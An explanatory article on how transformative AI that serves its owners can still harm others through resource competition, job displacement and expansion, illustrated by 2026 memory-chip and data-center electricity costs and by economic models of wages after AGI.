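# Risks from benign transformative AI: resource use, displacement and crowding out

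## What a benign AI outcome is and how it can still cost others

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. It can harm other people even when it works as its makers and users intend. It can use land or energy that others need, do the work they rely on for income, or help its owners expand into places where others would have lived. Much of the writing on the dangers of transformative AI concerns different risks, in which systems escape human control or people use them as weapons.

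The American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016. Karnofsky's *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence* defined it by its effects and left open which abilities the AI would have, whereas "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" name levels of ability. Muehlhauser wrote in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* that readers tended to underestimate the size of the change because they thought of the "fourth industrial revolution" that businesspeople talk about. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed far more after the industrial revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars. A technology with effects on that scale would change wages, prices and land use even for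 people who never use it.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It may be fast or slow, and the speed matters to anyone who stands to lose, because people can retrain, move house or pass a law in ten years but mostly can't in ten weeks.

In a benign outcome, AI does what the people it serves want, whether or not others gain. "Benign" describes the AI's relation to those people, so a benign outcome can still be ruinous for most of the people alive. In a malign outcome, AI pursues its own goals, against human interests or with indifference to them. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave the stock example on the podcast AXRP (2021) of an AI whose goal is a future with a lot of paperclips, in a world where humanity wants to flourish. People disagree about how much better a benign outcome would be than a malign one for those who lose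 out.

### Aligned with whom

Researchers call an AI system aligned when it pursues the right goals, but their definitions differ on whose goals those are. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) collects several of these definitions. It quotes Paul Christiano, who counts an AI as aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 benchmark, coherent extrapolated volition, is roughly what humanity would wish for if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be and had matured further together. The computer scientist Stuart Russell wants to avoid machines whose objectives are "imperfectly aligned with our own", but does not specify whom "our" refers to.

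Suppose a landlord uses an AI to set rents that earn as much money as possible, and it does this well. The system is aligned with the landlord under Christiano's definition. Under Yudkowsky's, whether it is aligned depends on whether a wiser humanity would want those rents. Under Russell's, nobody can tell whether it is aligned until someone specifies who the "we" in his definition refers to.

Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. A benign outcome requires only direct alignment, which means that a system's goals are consistent with those of its operator, regardless of how it affects anyone else. Social alignment means that its goals are consistent with those of society, counting the welfare of everyone it affects.

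It is also unclear which aspect of a person an AI should follow. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests and values, and points out that an AI that follows one of these may act quite differently from an AI that follows another. But even a system that serves its owner's deepest interests could still take the neighbors' water. Gabriel and Keeling argue in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025) that "follow human intentions" gives incomplete guidance once an AI deals with several parties.

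A developer may be unable to align an AI with everyone, because when people disagree there may be no single ranking of outcomes to align it with. Suppose three neighbors vote on what to do with an empty lot. The first ranks a park above apartments and apartments above parking. The second's order is apartments, parking, park, and the third's is parking, park, apartments. By two votes to one, the park beats the apartments, the apartments beat the parking and the parking beats the park. Condorcet noticed this kind of circle in 1785. In 1950 Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, any rule that turns individual rankings into a social one must break some mild condition of fairness or consistency, unless one person dictates the result. Korinek and Balwit conclude that social alignment can cover only those choices on which people largely agree. People often disagree about who should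 get a scarce resource, which leaves the matter to politics. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) likewise favors principles that come out of a fair process of public deliberation.

A system can do its job almost perfectly and openly, yet still be misaligned because it serves one group at the expense of others. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, treats this as a separate kind of failure that better engineering of the system's objectives won't fix. LaCroix says people should ask whether a system is aligned enough, "for whom, and at what cost".

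The companies that build leading models give some consideration to people outside the exchange between a model and its users. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) says models should stay faithful to human intent and oversight. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the work within those applications, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Model Spec also lists care for those affected and harm minimization among its values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users and developers can change most of the rules, with firm limits where people need protection. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the "principals" on whose behalf a model acts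 from third parties whose interests it should weigh. It compares the model to a contractor who builds what clients want but respects the safety codes that protect other people.

These provisions go beyond bare direct alignment, but they work best on harms that a model can trace to a single act. Askell and colleagues want a model to consider how likely and how severe a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they consented, and what difference the model's own action makes. Answering one user changes the price of electricity too little to measure, so a model that weighs each request correctly will answer it, even though a trillion such answers may change the price considerably.

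### Three channels of harm

The first channel is the use of rival resources, meaning resources such as land, energy or matter that one party's use takes away from others. For example, when people from the city start renting cottages in a fishing village, they may only want a home near the sea, but the fisherman's daughter can no longer afford one. Economists call it crowding out when some people leave others with less of a rival resource, whether by outbidding them or by getting there first.

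Displacement is the loss of a job, a home, a habitat or a political role because something else now fills it. When a supermarket installs self-checkout machines, shoppers get out faster and the store saves on wages, but a cashier loses her job. She has lost the buyer for her labor, the only thing she had to sell, even though nobody has taken a resource from her. If machines do the same work everywhere, she won't find another buyer. People can also slowly lose their political roles once governments stop depending on their work, which some authors call gradual disempowerment.

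The third channel is expansion that others cannot stop. When a suburb spreads over a meadow where skylarks nest, the families who move in have nothing against skylarks and may enjoy hearing them. But skylarks own no land and cannot bid, sue or vote. The fisherman's daughter could have stayed in the village if she had been richer, but skylarks have no way to refuse. The same is true of people who face a power too strong to resist and people not yet born.

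The channels can overlap. The families who leave the village have lost both a rival resource and a home.

### Costs through prices and direct costs

Korinek and Balwit say an AI system creates an externality whenever it affects others without their agreement and without compensation from whoever benefits. Their examples include surveillance and manipulation of buyers, which harm people directly, and lower wages, which result when AI displaces workers and demand for labor falls. Economists call the wage loss a pecuniary externality because it occurs through a market price.

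Adding up the gains and losses shows the difference. Suppose the village has 100 cottages, all rented at $1,000 a month, and no room to build. Twenty newcomers arrive who will each pay at least $1,500. The rent rises to $1,500, and the 20 local households that can't or won't pay it leave. The 80 that stay each pay the landlords $500 more, or $40,000 a month in total. The landlords also collect $10,000 more from the newcomers than they did from the tenants who left. By the usual economic measure, each household that left has lost at most $500 a month, because it would not have paid $1,500 for what used to cost $1,000, so these households together lose at most $10,000. The landlords therefore gain $50,000, the tenants lose at most $50,000, and the newcomers came by choice, so the group as a whole is no poorer in money terms.

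Now suppose that a factory opens instead, and each of the 100 households would pay $500 a month to be rid of the factory's smoke. The households again lose $50,000 a month, but this time nobody receives it. The factory may still be worth having despite this loss.

For this reason economists commonly favor taxes or limits on pollution but are slower to object to a price rise. Higher prices are also useful because they can increase supply. Where there is room to build, higher rents attract builders, and the new houses bring rents partway back down. If the resource is fixed, no new supply can lower its price.

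The calculation for the village leaves out how poor the losers are. The amount people would pay depends on what they have. A family with an income of $1,400 a month cannot offer $1,500 for any home, so its loss counts as at most $400, even if the family ends up sleeping in a car. A dollar also does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Economists often assume that every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being. On that assumption, if $500 a month passes from a tenant who lives on $2,000 to a landlord who lives on $20,000, the tenant loses about twelve times as much well-being as the landlord gains.

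A rise in food prices can kill people. A family that earns $100 a month and spends $60 of it on grain would need $120 to buy the same amount if the price doubled. The grain sellers would profit, but their profits wouldn't help that family.

Whether the village is better off therefore depends on how one scores the outcome. Economists use a social welfare function, a formula that gives each possible outcome a number. Korinek and Balwit describe one that adds up everyone's consumption, and by that formula the higher rent does no harm. A Rawlsian function, named after the philosopher John Rawls, scores an outcome only by how the worst-off person fares, so the village's score depends on the family in the car. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a great deal of value and displaces some jobs may well be worth having if society would choose that balance, so they don't ask AI developers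 to avoid every externality.

### Intent, indifference and side effects

People can suffer the same loss from different causes. Someone may harm them on purpose, or through indifference, giving their interests no weight. The harm may also be a side effect of serving someone else, caused by a system that would have avoided it if that had required only a small sacrifice.

A rough test is to ask what the party responsible for a harm would give up to cause or prevent it. A malicious party would give up something to cause it. Christiano's paperclip-making AI would give up nothing either way. The people whom a benign AI serves would usually give up something to prevent harm to others, but how much is an open question.

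The same AI system can cause the same harm either as an unforeseen side effect or through its owner's indifference. Korinek and Balwit imagine a developer, Mark, whose recommendation model maximizes engagement on a social network and also increases political polarization. In one version, Mark did not foresee the polarization and is dismayed by it. Korinek and Balwit class this as a failure of direct alignment, because Mark gave the system too narrow a goal, which conflicted with something he himself cares about. In the other version, Mark finds out and changes nothing, which they class as a failure of social alignment. In that case, the owner shows the indifference that people fear in a malign AI.

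Blame is also a poor guide to the size of the damage. Askell and colleagues regard direct harms as generally worse than harms that come about through someone else's free choice. For example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a class to a future burglar. By that standard, the newcomers in the fishing village have done almost nothing wrong, even though 20 households have lost their homes.

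The cause of harm matters more when choosing a remedy. People need defenses against malice, and an indifferent AI has no reason to listen to their objections. A human owner who causes harm as a side effect is still open to persuasion, and to taxes, lawsuits and elections for as long as those bind the owner.

### Four questions for each case

Any particular case of benign harm raises four questions:

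1. Whom does the AI serve, and who pays?
2. Which resource, if any, is rival?
3. Could anyone compensate the losers?
4. Can anyone reverse the loss?

The same person may both gain and lose. The cashier shops too, and self-checkout saves her a few minutes a week, but that doesn't make up for losing her wage. Owners of whatever becomes scarce can also gain, even if they aren't the immediate users. The landlords in the village, for example, gained the most without doing anything.

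The second question separates shortages that more production can cure from those it can't. Builders can add houses and farmers can often grow more grain, but nobody can add to the Earth's land area or the sunlight that falls on it. Sometimes the goods are still available but the loser, like the cashier, lacks the income to buy them.

Losers often go uncompensated even when the winners could afford to pay them. The landlords could repay the tenants' whole loss, as economists measure it, and be no worse off than before, but nothing in the rental market makes them do so. Economists call a change a Kaldor–Hicks improvement if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. Money also cannot compensate some losers, such as the skylarks, though another meadow might make up for the one they lost.

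Rents can fall again, though the families who left may not come back. But if the meadow held the last skylarks, their loss is permanent. People can wait to see how bad a reversible loss is and settle the compensation afterward. Anyone who wants to protect the losers from a permanent loss has to act before it happens, usually with less evidence and against owners who have done nothing illegal.

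## Data centers, electricity and memory chips in 2026

Companies that build data centers for AI already bid against households for electricity and against phone makers for memory chips. AI is not yet transformative, but this is the only case of crowding out by AI with measured prices and quantities.

### Memory chips

Phones, PCs and AI servers all need DRAM, which holds the data a processor is working on, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM. AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked DRAM chips. Micron has estimated that a gigabyte of it takes about three times as much manufacturing capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. By the end of 2025, demand for memory from AI data centers exceeded what factories could make, according to *Global Memory Shortage Crisis* (2025),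 an analysis by IDC, a firm that tracks device sales.

The largest buyers responded by reserving supply years ahead. Memory contracts used to last 12 months, and neither side could really enforce them. *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026) reports that most of Micron's new contracts run for about five years, to the end of 2030. The customer pays for the agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery, and no clause lets it leave early. Most contracts set maximum and minimum prices, and Micron expects that even at the minimum price, its profit margin will be well above any earlier peak in the industry. By June 2026 Micron had 16 such agreements, backed by $22 billion in prepayments and similar commitments.

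Samsung's chip supply contracts last at least five years and will cover 60% to 70% of its future capacity, according to TechSpot's *Samsung is locking in five-year chip deals* (2026). The company has signed with the five biggest data center firms and is close to deals with five other large customers, as Reuters reported in *Samsung Sees Chip Shortage Extending To 2028, Touts Long-Term Supply Deals* (2026).

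IDC estimated in December 2026 that supply agreements and locked-in AI orders together take about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity. Some of that half goes to carmakers, which have also signed agreements with Micron. A phone maker without a contract has to bid for the other half against AI companies that want more than they reserved.

Phone makers' memory costs rose by about 350% in a year, according to IDC's *Global Smartphone Shipments Drop Record High of 22% in Q3 2026* (2026). Suppose a $150 phone used to contain $20 worth of memory and a $1,000 phone $60 worth. The same memory now costs $70 more in the cheap phone, or 47% of its price, and $210 more in the expensive one, or 21% of its price, so the cheap phone becomes unprofitable first.

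The AI companies pay the higher prices too. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) projects that the major cloud companies' capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and by another 50% in 2027, with memory's share growing from 47% in 2026 to 68% in 2027. On those figures, for every $100 they spent in 2025, they would spend $93 on memory and $105 on everything else in 2026, then $202 on memory and $95 on everything else in 2027. Memory would absorb the entire increase in their 2027 budgets. Much of that money pays for higher prices, so the memory makers are in the position of the landlords in the fishing village.

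### Fewer cheap phones

In the third quarter of 2026, manufacturers shipped 255 million smartphones, 22% fewer than a year earlier, the steepest fall IDC has recorded. The table gives IDC's December 2 forecasts, as reported in Gangwar's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (2026) and GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026). The 2025 figures for the average phone price and for PCs are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

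| | 2025 | 2026 (forecast) | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average smartphone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| Smartphones under $200 | 533 million | no figure reported | about 180 million |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

IDC also expects PC prices to rise by 15.7% in 2027.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much more a given phone costs. If a store stops selling its cheapest phones, its average price goes up even if the price of each remaining phone stays the same. IDC expects the major brands to raise their prices by 10% to 30%.

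Shipments of phones under $200 fall by about 353 million between 2025 and 2027, more than the whole market's decline of about 314 million, so shipments of phones above $200 rise slightly. Some of the phones above $200 will be models that used to sell for less, which a buyer with $150 to spend cannot afford.

These buyers live mostly in poorer countries. For 2027, IDC expects phone shipments to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa and by 4.5% in Western Europe. Many people will keep an old phone for longer, which is a modest loss. The loss is greater for someone who was about to buy a first smartphone, especially where people bank by phone. These losses are hard to weigh against AI's benefits because more than a billion people use AI, many of them on cheap phones.

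IDC has repeatedly lowered its forecast for phone shipments in 2027. In February 2026 it expected growth of 2%. By May, IDC (2026) expected a fall of 1.1%, and by December a fall of 12.6%. Counterpoint, another research firm, forecast in November that shipments would fall by 6%. Both firms expect cheap phones to be affected most, and this is better established than the size of the total decline.

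### How a data center changes household electricity bills

Data centers used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's consumption, according to an International Energy Agency estimate cited in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). The agency expects their electricity use to more than double by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this use, because data centers also run banking, streaming and the rest of the internet.

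A new data center can lower other customers' electricity bills. Much of what households pay covers wires, poles and substations, which cost about the same however much power flows through them. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year and sells a million megawatt-hours, so its fixed costs are $100 per megawatt-hour. A data center then buys another 250,000 megawatt-hours. If the utility spends $10 million a year on new equipment to serve it, fixed costs fall to $88 per megawatt-hour, but if it spends $40 million, they rise to $112. The data center saves other customers money only if it pays more toward the fixed costs than it adds to them.

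Grid upgrades are therefore a large part of the dispute. A data center usually pays for its own connection, but all customers commonly share the cost of long-distance lines. If a utility builds for a data center that never opens, other customers may have to pay for equipment nobody needs. In 2025 Ohio regulators responded to this risk by requiring new data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve for up to 12 years, even if they use less. Requests for connections then fell by more than half, which suggests that many had been speculative.

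Capacity auctions can raise other customers' bills even when a data center pays all of its own costs. In some regions the grid operator pays power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. It holds an auction, and every plant it accepts gets the same price. Suppose a region buys 100 units of capacity at $30 each, and data centers then raise the need to 105. If power plants are scarce, the price might jump to $270. The data centers pay $1,350 for their five units, but everyone else pays $27,000 for the 100 units that used to cost $3,000.

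Something similar happened in PJM, the grid that covers all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. The auction price for capacity rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2024 to $269.92 for the next, and the total cost rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that total to data centers, including some that utilities expected but had not yet connected. The next two auctions ended at a price cap, at about $329 and $333. Most of this cost is a transfer from electricity customers to power plant owners. The high price is supposed to attract new plants, but customers have to pay it for years before those plants open.

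The best evidence that growing demand need not raise electricity prices comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle, which found in 2025 that average inflation-adjusted prices tended to fall between 2019 and 2024 in the states where demand grew fastest. But their data end before the high prices from the PJM auctions reached customers' bills, and it is easier to spread fixed costs over more demand while a grid still has spare capacity.

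A study for Virginia's legislature reached a similar conclusion. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world, and the study found that they were paying the full cost of their service in 2024. But it estimated that future demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, because the state would need so many new power plants and lines. Data centers probably raised household bills little while they were using up spare capacity, but they now raise bills in regions with little capacity left, such as PJM.

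Sometimes the scarce resource is a grid connection, which goes to whoever applies first. Starting in 2022, some housing developers in West London learned that they might have to wait until 2037 for an electricity connection. Data centers had reserved much of the local capacity, though they were not the only cause. In Ireland, data centers' share of electricity demand rose from 5% in 2015 to 22% in 2024. Irish regulators now require new data centers to provide generation or storage that matches the power they request.

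### Water and air pollution

Many data centers cool their computers by evaporating water. Berkeley Lab estimated that US data centers consumed about 17 billion gallons this way in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them consumed about 211 billion more. US golf courses used around 550 billion gallons in 2020. The water that data centers use on site is therefore minor at the national scale, though AI has grown a great deal since 2023.

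The effect on a single town can be much larger. In The Dalles, a city of about 16,000 people in Oregon, Google's data centers used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Marciniak recounts that in 2024 a Chilean court partly annulled the approval of a Google data center in Santiago because the environmental assessment had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said a new one would use air cooling, which saves water on site but generally takes more electricity.

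Pollution is also mostly a local problem. When xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, could not get enough grid power for its data center in Memphis, it brought in gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 of them in 2025 and estimated that they could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. That is less than 0.1% of US emissions, but it would probably have made the site the largest industrial source in the city. The county later issued a permit for 15 turbines that limits emissions to under 100 tons a year, so most of this pollution was avoidable.

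Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, and Caltech estimated in 2024 that pollution from US data centers and the power plants that supply them could cause about 1,300 early deaths a year by 2030. That would be around 1% of US deaths commonly attributed to air pollution. These deaths would be a direct harm, unlike a higher capacity price.

### The votes of November 2026

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures on data centers and sided against the industry in 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). Ohio had 21 of the measures. Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter. In Piqua, Ohio, where Meta plans a $1 billion data center, residents recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had supported it. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review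 of industrial projects.

Opposition extends beyond those towns. In an NBC News exit poll, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data center in their community. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports that organizers in Florida heard about utility bills at almost every door, and connects the votes to older campaigns against pollution in Black neighborhoods. Opponents also object to tax breaks. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) cites an estimate that Texas's sales tax exemption for data centers will cost the state about $3.3 billion.

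The industry had tried to answer these complaints before the vote. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay rates that cover the full cost of its power, replenish more water than it withdraws and stop asking for local property tax breaks. In February Anthropic said it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centers need and cover the price increases they cause for consumers. If the company can measure those increases and does pay them, the winners will actually be compensating the losers. Companies also point to tax revenue, and the Virginia study found that data centers supplied as much as 31% of a locality's revenue.

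A town's ban on data centers can protect its water, air and land, but it does little to limit its electricity bills. PJM's capacity price applies across much of the region, so the town will pay nearly the same price if the developer builds in the next county. Statewide limits would have more effect. According to Stanciuc, Goldman Sachs says that states likely to restrict data centers hold about 45% of planned US capacity. People in Kenya who can no longer afford a phone have no vote on these restrictions or on Samsung's contracts.

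### Which costs will last

The memory shortage should end because companies can build more factories, but these take years to build. The long contracts may help by assuring memory makers of buyers. Samsung expects the shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026, as Chen reported in *Samsung* (2026), and IDC expects no relief before the second half of 2028. TrendForce thinks prices of some older phone memory could start to fall in 2027, partly because phone makers are making fewer phones.

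Cheap devices may not come back even then. In February, IDC analysts Popal and Jeronimo (2026) called phones under $100, a category of 171 million devices, "permanently uneconomical". A new manufacturer or a glut of memory could prove this price forecast wrong. Memory makers have often overbuilt and then had to sell cheaply.

Electricity shortages should also ease as companies add power plants and power lines, though customers will pay for them for decades. Adding supply can't reverse deaths from pollution, and an overused aquifer may take generations to refill.

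Scaling up today's figures would be a poor way to predict the effects of transformative AI. Data centers use a small share of the world's electricity, while a fully automated economy could need far more than the world now produces. AI and robots might also build factories and power plants much faster than people can. But timing would still matter. When demand doubles in a year and a new factory takes three years to build, the highest bidders get the available supply, and the shortage lasts until supply catches up with demand.

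The people who lose out today still have their incomes. Someone who can't afford a new phone in 2027 can save up for one or wait for the price to fall. If AI also took over that person's job, waiting would not help unless they had money from another source.

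## Human wages once AI can do every job

Several economists have modeled an economy in which AI and robots can do every job, including any new jobs that appear. They call such AI artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In almost all of their models, output grows enormously and the share of national income that workers receive as pay falls toward zero. The economists disagree about what happens to wages.

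Labor's share of income can fall while wages rise. American workers now receive about 60% of national income. If output grew 100-fold and their share fell to 6%, they would still earn ten times as much in total as they do today. The US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that more automation would lower it further but raise the average wage, though pay might fall in some sectors. That estimate assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling labor and capital doubles output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews the wider literature and finds that wages could rise or fall. Much depends on whether natural resources run short and which kinds of machines people develop.

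### Wages when land is fixed

In January 2025 Matthew Barnett argued, in an essay for the research group Epoch AI, that AGI could push human wages below subsistence, the least a person needs to stay alive. He used a standard formula for output:

Y = A · L^a · K^b · W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is the number of workers and K is capital, such as machines, buildings and roads. W is land or any other essential resource in fixed supply. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. Because AGI can replace a worker in any job, each AI worker counts toward L.

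In a competitive market, a worker earns what one more worker would add to output. That is the derivative of Y with respect to L:

wage = a · A · L^(a−1) · K^b · W^c

Better technology and more capital raise the wage, while more workers lower it because a − 1 is negative. If AI multiplies both labor and capital by n while land stays the same, the wage changes by a factor of n^(a−1) · n^b, which equals n^(−c) because a, b and c add up to 1.

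If c is 0.1, land receives a tenth of all income. Multiplying labor and capital by 100 then raises output 63-fold and cuts the wage to 63% of its old level. Technology would have to improve by 58% to restore the wage, which would take about 23 years at 2% a year.

Landowners do much better, because rents rise 63-fold along with output. An hour's pay therefore buys only a hundredth as much land as before. If land makes up 30% of the cost of growing food, it buys about a quarter as much food.

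Even so, a fixed supply of land lowers wages slowly. A worker who can now buy 50 times the food she needs would be left with just enough to eat only after labor and capital had grown about 460,000-fold with no improvement in technology.

Wages could fall much faster if AI workers multiplied before anyone built the factories and roads they need. With a at 0.6, multiplying labor alone by 100 cuts the wage to 16% of its original level. Barnett thinks this could happen, because the world's supply of computing power doubles every few years, while doubling the US railroad network would be a huge project. But AI could also speed up construction and research, so he finds it plausible that wages will hold steady or rise for many years after AGI arrives.

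He is more pessimistic about the long run because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, more AI workers and machines share the same land and energy, and wages fall.

Before the Industrial Revolution, wages couldn't stay below subsistence for long, because some people starved, workers became scarcer and pay recovered. AI workers would remove this limit, because their number can keep growing as long as the wage covers the cost of running them. A human body uses about 2.4 kilowatt-hours of energy a day, which costs around 40 cents as electricity in the US and several dollars as food. Barnett expects an AI to get more work done than a person with the same energy, since it doesn't tire or lose concentration. Wages could therefore settle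 well below what a person can live on.

Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of human wages falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds take into account laws that protect human jobs and customers who prefer human workers, but they are his judgment and do not follow from the formula. A crash within 20 years would probably require AI workers to multiply faster than other capital, because the fixed supply of land lowers wages slowly. He doesn't predict mass starvation, because people may also have income from investments, governments or charity.

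### Wages tied to the cost of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, is more hopeful about wages. In his model, the economy has two scarce resources, human skill and compute (the capacity of the world's computers). He defines AGI as the knowledge of how to do any job with enough compute.

Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. His examples include producing energy, growing food and delivering goods. He calls all other work supplementary, and suggests that it might include hospitality, crafts and literature. AI eventually does at least part of every kind of bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people could never supply enough of it. Some supplementary work may stay with people because automating it isn't worth the compute.

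A worker's pay then depends on how much compute she saves. Suppose an AI needs 1,000 units of compute to do an hour of a bookkeeper's work, and each unit could produce 5 cents' worth of goods elsewhere. An employer will pay a human bookkeeper $50 an hour, because hiring her frees compute worth that much. People in supplementary jobs that employers haven't automated earn less than the cost of the compute needed to replace them, since otherwise employers would automate those jobs too.

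The effect of better software on these wages depends on which jobs it improves. If every job came to need a tenth of the compute, each unit of compute would produce ten times as much, and the bookkeeper would still earn $50. If only bookkeeping did, her pay would drop to about $5.

In the long run, output is proportional to Q + H, where Q is the world's compute and H is the compute needed to replace all human work, and labor's share is at most H / (Q + H). Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10^21. Eight billion brains would therefore perform between 8 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^27, at least 80,000 times as many as the computers. If replacing a person takes about as much compute as a brain performs, then once the world's compute reached 10^30 operations a second, labor's share would be at most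 0.8% on the high brain estimate and 0.008% on the low one. At 10^54, an estimate of what might be possible in the long run, it would be less than one part in 10^26, though wages would not have to fall for this to happen.

Restrepo argues that average wages would be at least as high after AGI as before. If 1% of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as before, they would produce 1% of what the old economy produced. In a competitive market, moving workers cannot raise total output, so these workers must have been adding, and earning, at least that much in the economy they left.

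The argument applies to workers as a group, and individuals can still lose. One of the few people who can do an essential task earns extra, but once AI can do the task, her pay drops to the cost of the compute needed for it. If compute is already plentiful by then, the drop is sudden.

### Whether anything else runs short

Workers in the zone without AI would also need somewhere to work. Suppose 100 farmers there grow 1,000 tons of grain on rented land and pay 100 tons of it in rent. If AI companies bid rents up 63-fold, as in the earlier example, the farmers would owe 6,300 tons. They would have to leave, even though they farm as well as before.

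Restrepo concedes this point. His argument about wages holds if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources, but fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for other finite ones. He assumes compute can grow without bound, so the energy and land that computers need never run short. Barnett assumes that at least one of these reaches a fixed limit and that people need it too. This is the main reason they disagree about wages.

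Restrepo replies first that AI would help expand the supply of energy and usable land, and second that people own land as well as their labor, so the sum of wages and rents would still rise. The second reply is right about the total, but farmers who rent their land would not receive the rents.

The limits look distant for now. Trammell and Korinek note that natural resources receive less than 5% of income, and that sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it. If land receives 5% of income, multiplying labor and capital by 100 would cut wages by only 21%, and a modest improvement in technology would make up for that. But energy use would grow 5,000-fold in only about 12 doublings, so how long Restrepo's assumption stays reasonable depends on how fast automated industry grows.

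In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell addresses the common question of why anyone would hire a person at a decent wage if a robot can do the same work for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. He argues that a kilowatt-hour that can do such valuable work will sell for a high price. Power plant owners would earn a lot, but workers would not necessarily earn less. Wages fall only if something makes each additional worker or robot less productive, such as having less land to work with. The table gives his results for an economy with a lot of capital and no change in the technology that makes people more productive.

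| If labor and capital both double, output | AI can replace people, but not perfectly | AI replaces people perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| less than doubles | Wages may rise or fall | Wages fall |
| doubles | Wages rise | Wages may rise or fall |
| more than doubles | Wages rise | Wages rise |

The top row shows the case where land is fixed. Barnett replied that he had set out almost exactly these conditions himself, and he thinks they are likely to hold eventually.

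Wages can also fall without a shortage of land if investors stop building the equipment that people use. The table leaves this out because it treats all capital as interchangeable. Trammell imagines an economy in which capital can either run fully automated factories or equip human workers. When the automated factories become more profitable, investors move money into them until both uses earn the same return. This crowds out investment in workers' equipment, so workers have fewer tools and produce less. If a third of the human sector's output goes to the owners of equipment, a fourfold rise in the productivity of the automated factories halves the wage, unless technology that helps human workers also improves.

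A fixed resource, such as land, lowers wages but helps preserve labor's share of income. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, points out that labor's share vanishes only if returns to capital stay high forever. If land runs short, building more robots eventually stops being worthwhile, so their number levels off and people keep some fraction of total income, though they could still be poor.

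### Wages before AI can do everything

Wages could collapse even while some tasks still require people. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide all work into small tasks that the economy needs in combination. People can do every task, and capital can do only the automated ones. As automation spreads, the same capital has to cover more tasks, and workers crowd into the ones that remain. Labor stays scarcer than capital until the automated fraction of tasks, Φ, reaches a threshold that depends on the amount of capital K and labor L:

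Φ = (K/L) / (1 + K/L)

Suppose there are 10 units of capital for each unit of labor. The threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. When machines can do 80% of tasks, there are 12.5 units of capital for each unit of automated work (10/0.8) but 5 units of labor for each unit of remaining work (1/0.2), so workers are scarce and their wages are high. At 91%, both figures are 11, and a worker earns no more than a unit of capital does.

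The fall can be abrupt. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with this much capital and tasks that depend heavily on one another, wages rise to more than six times their starting level as automation approaches 83% of tasks. They then fall by about 85%, back to where they started, before automation reaches 91%. By then, output has grown 11-fold. A worker looking only at her own pay would have had little warning of the fall.

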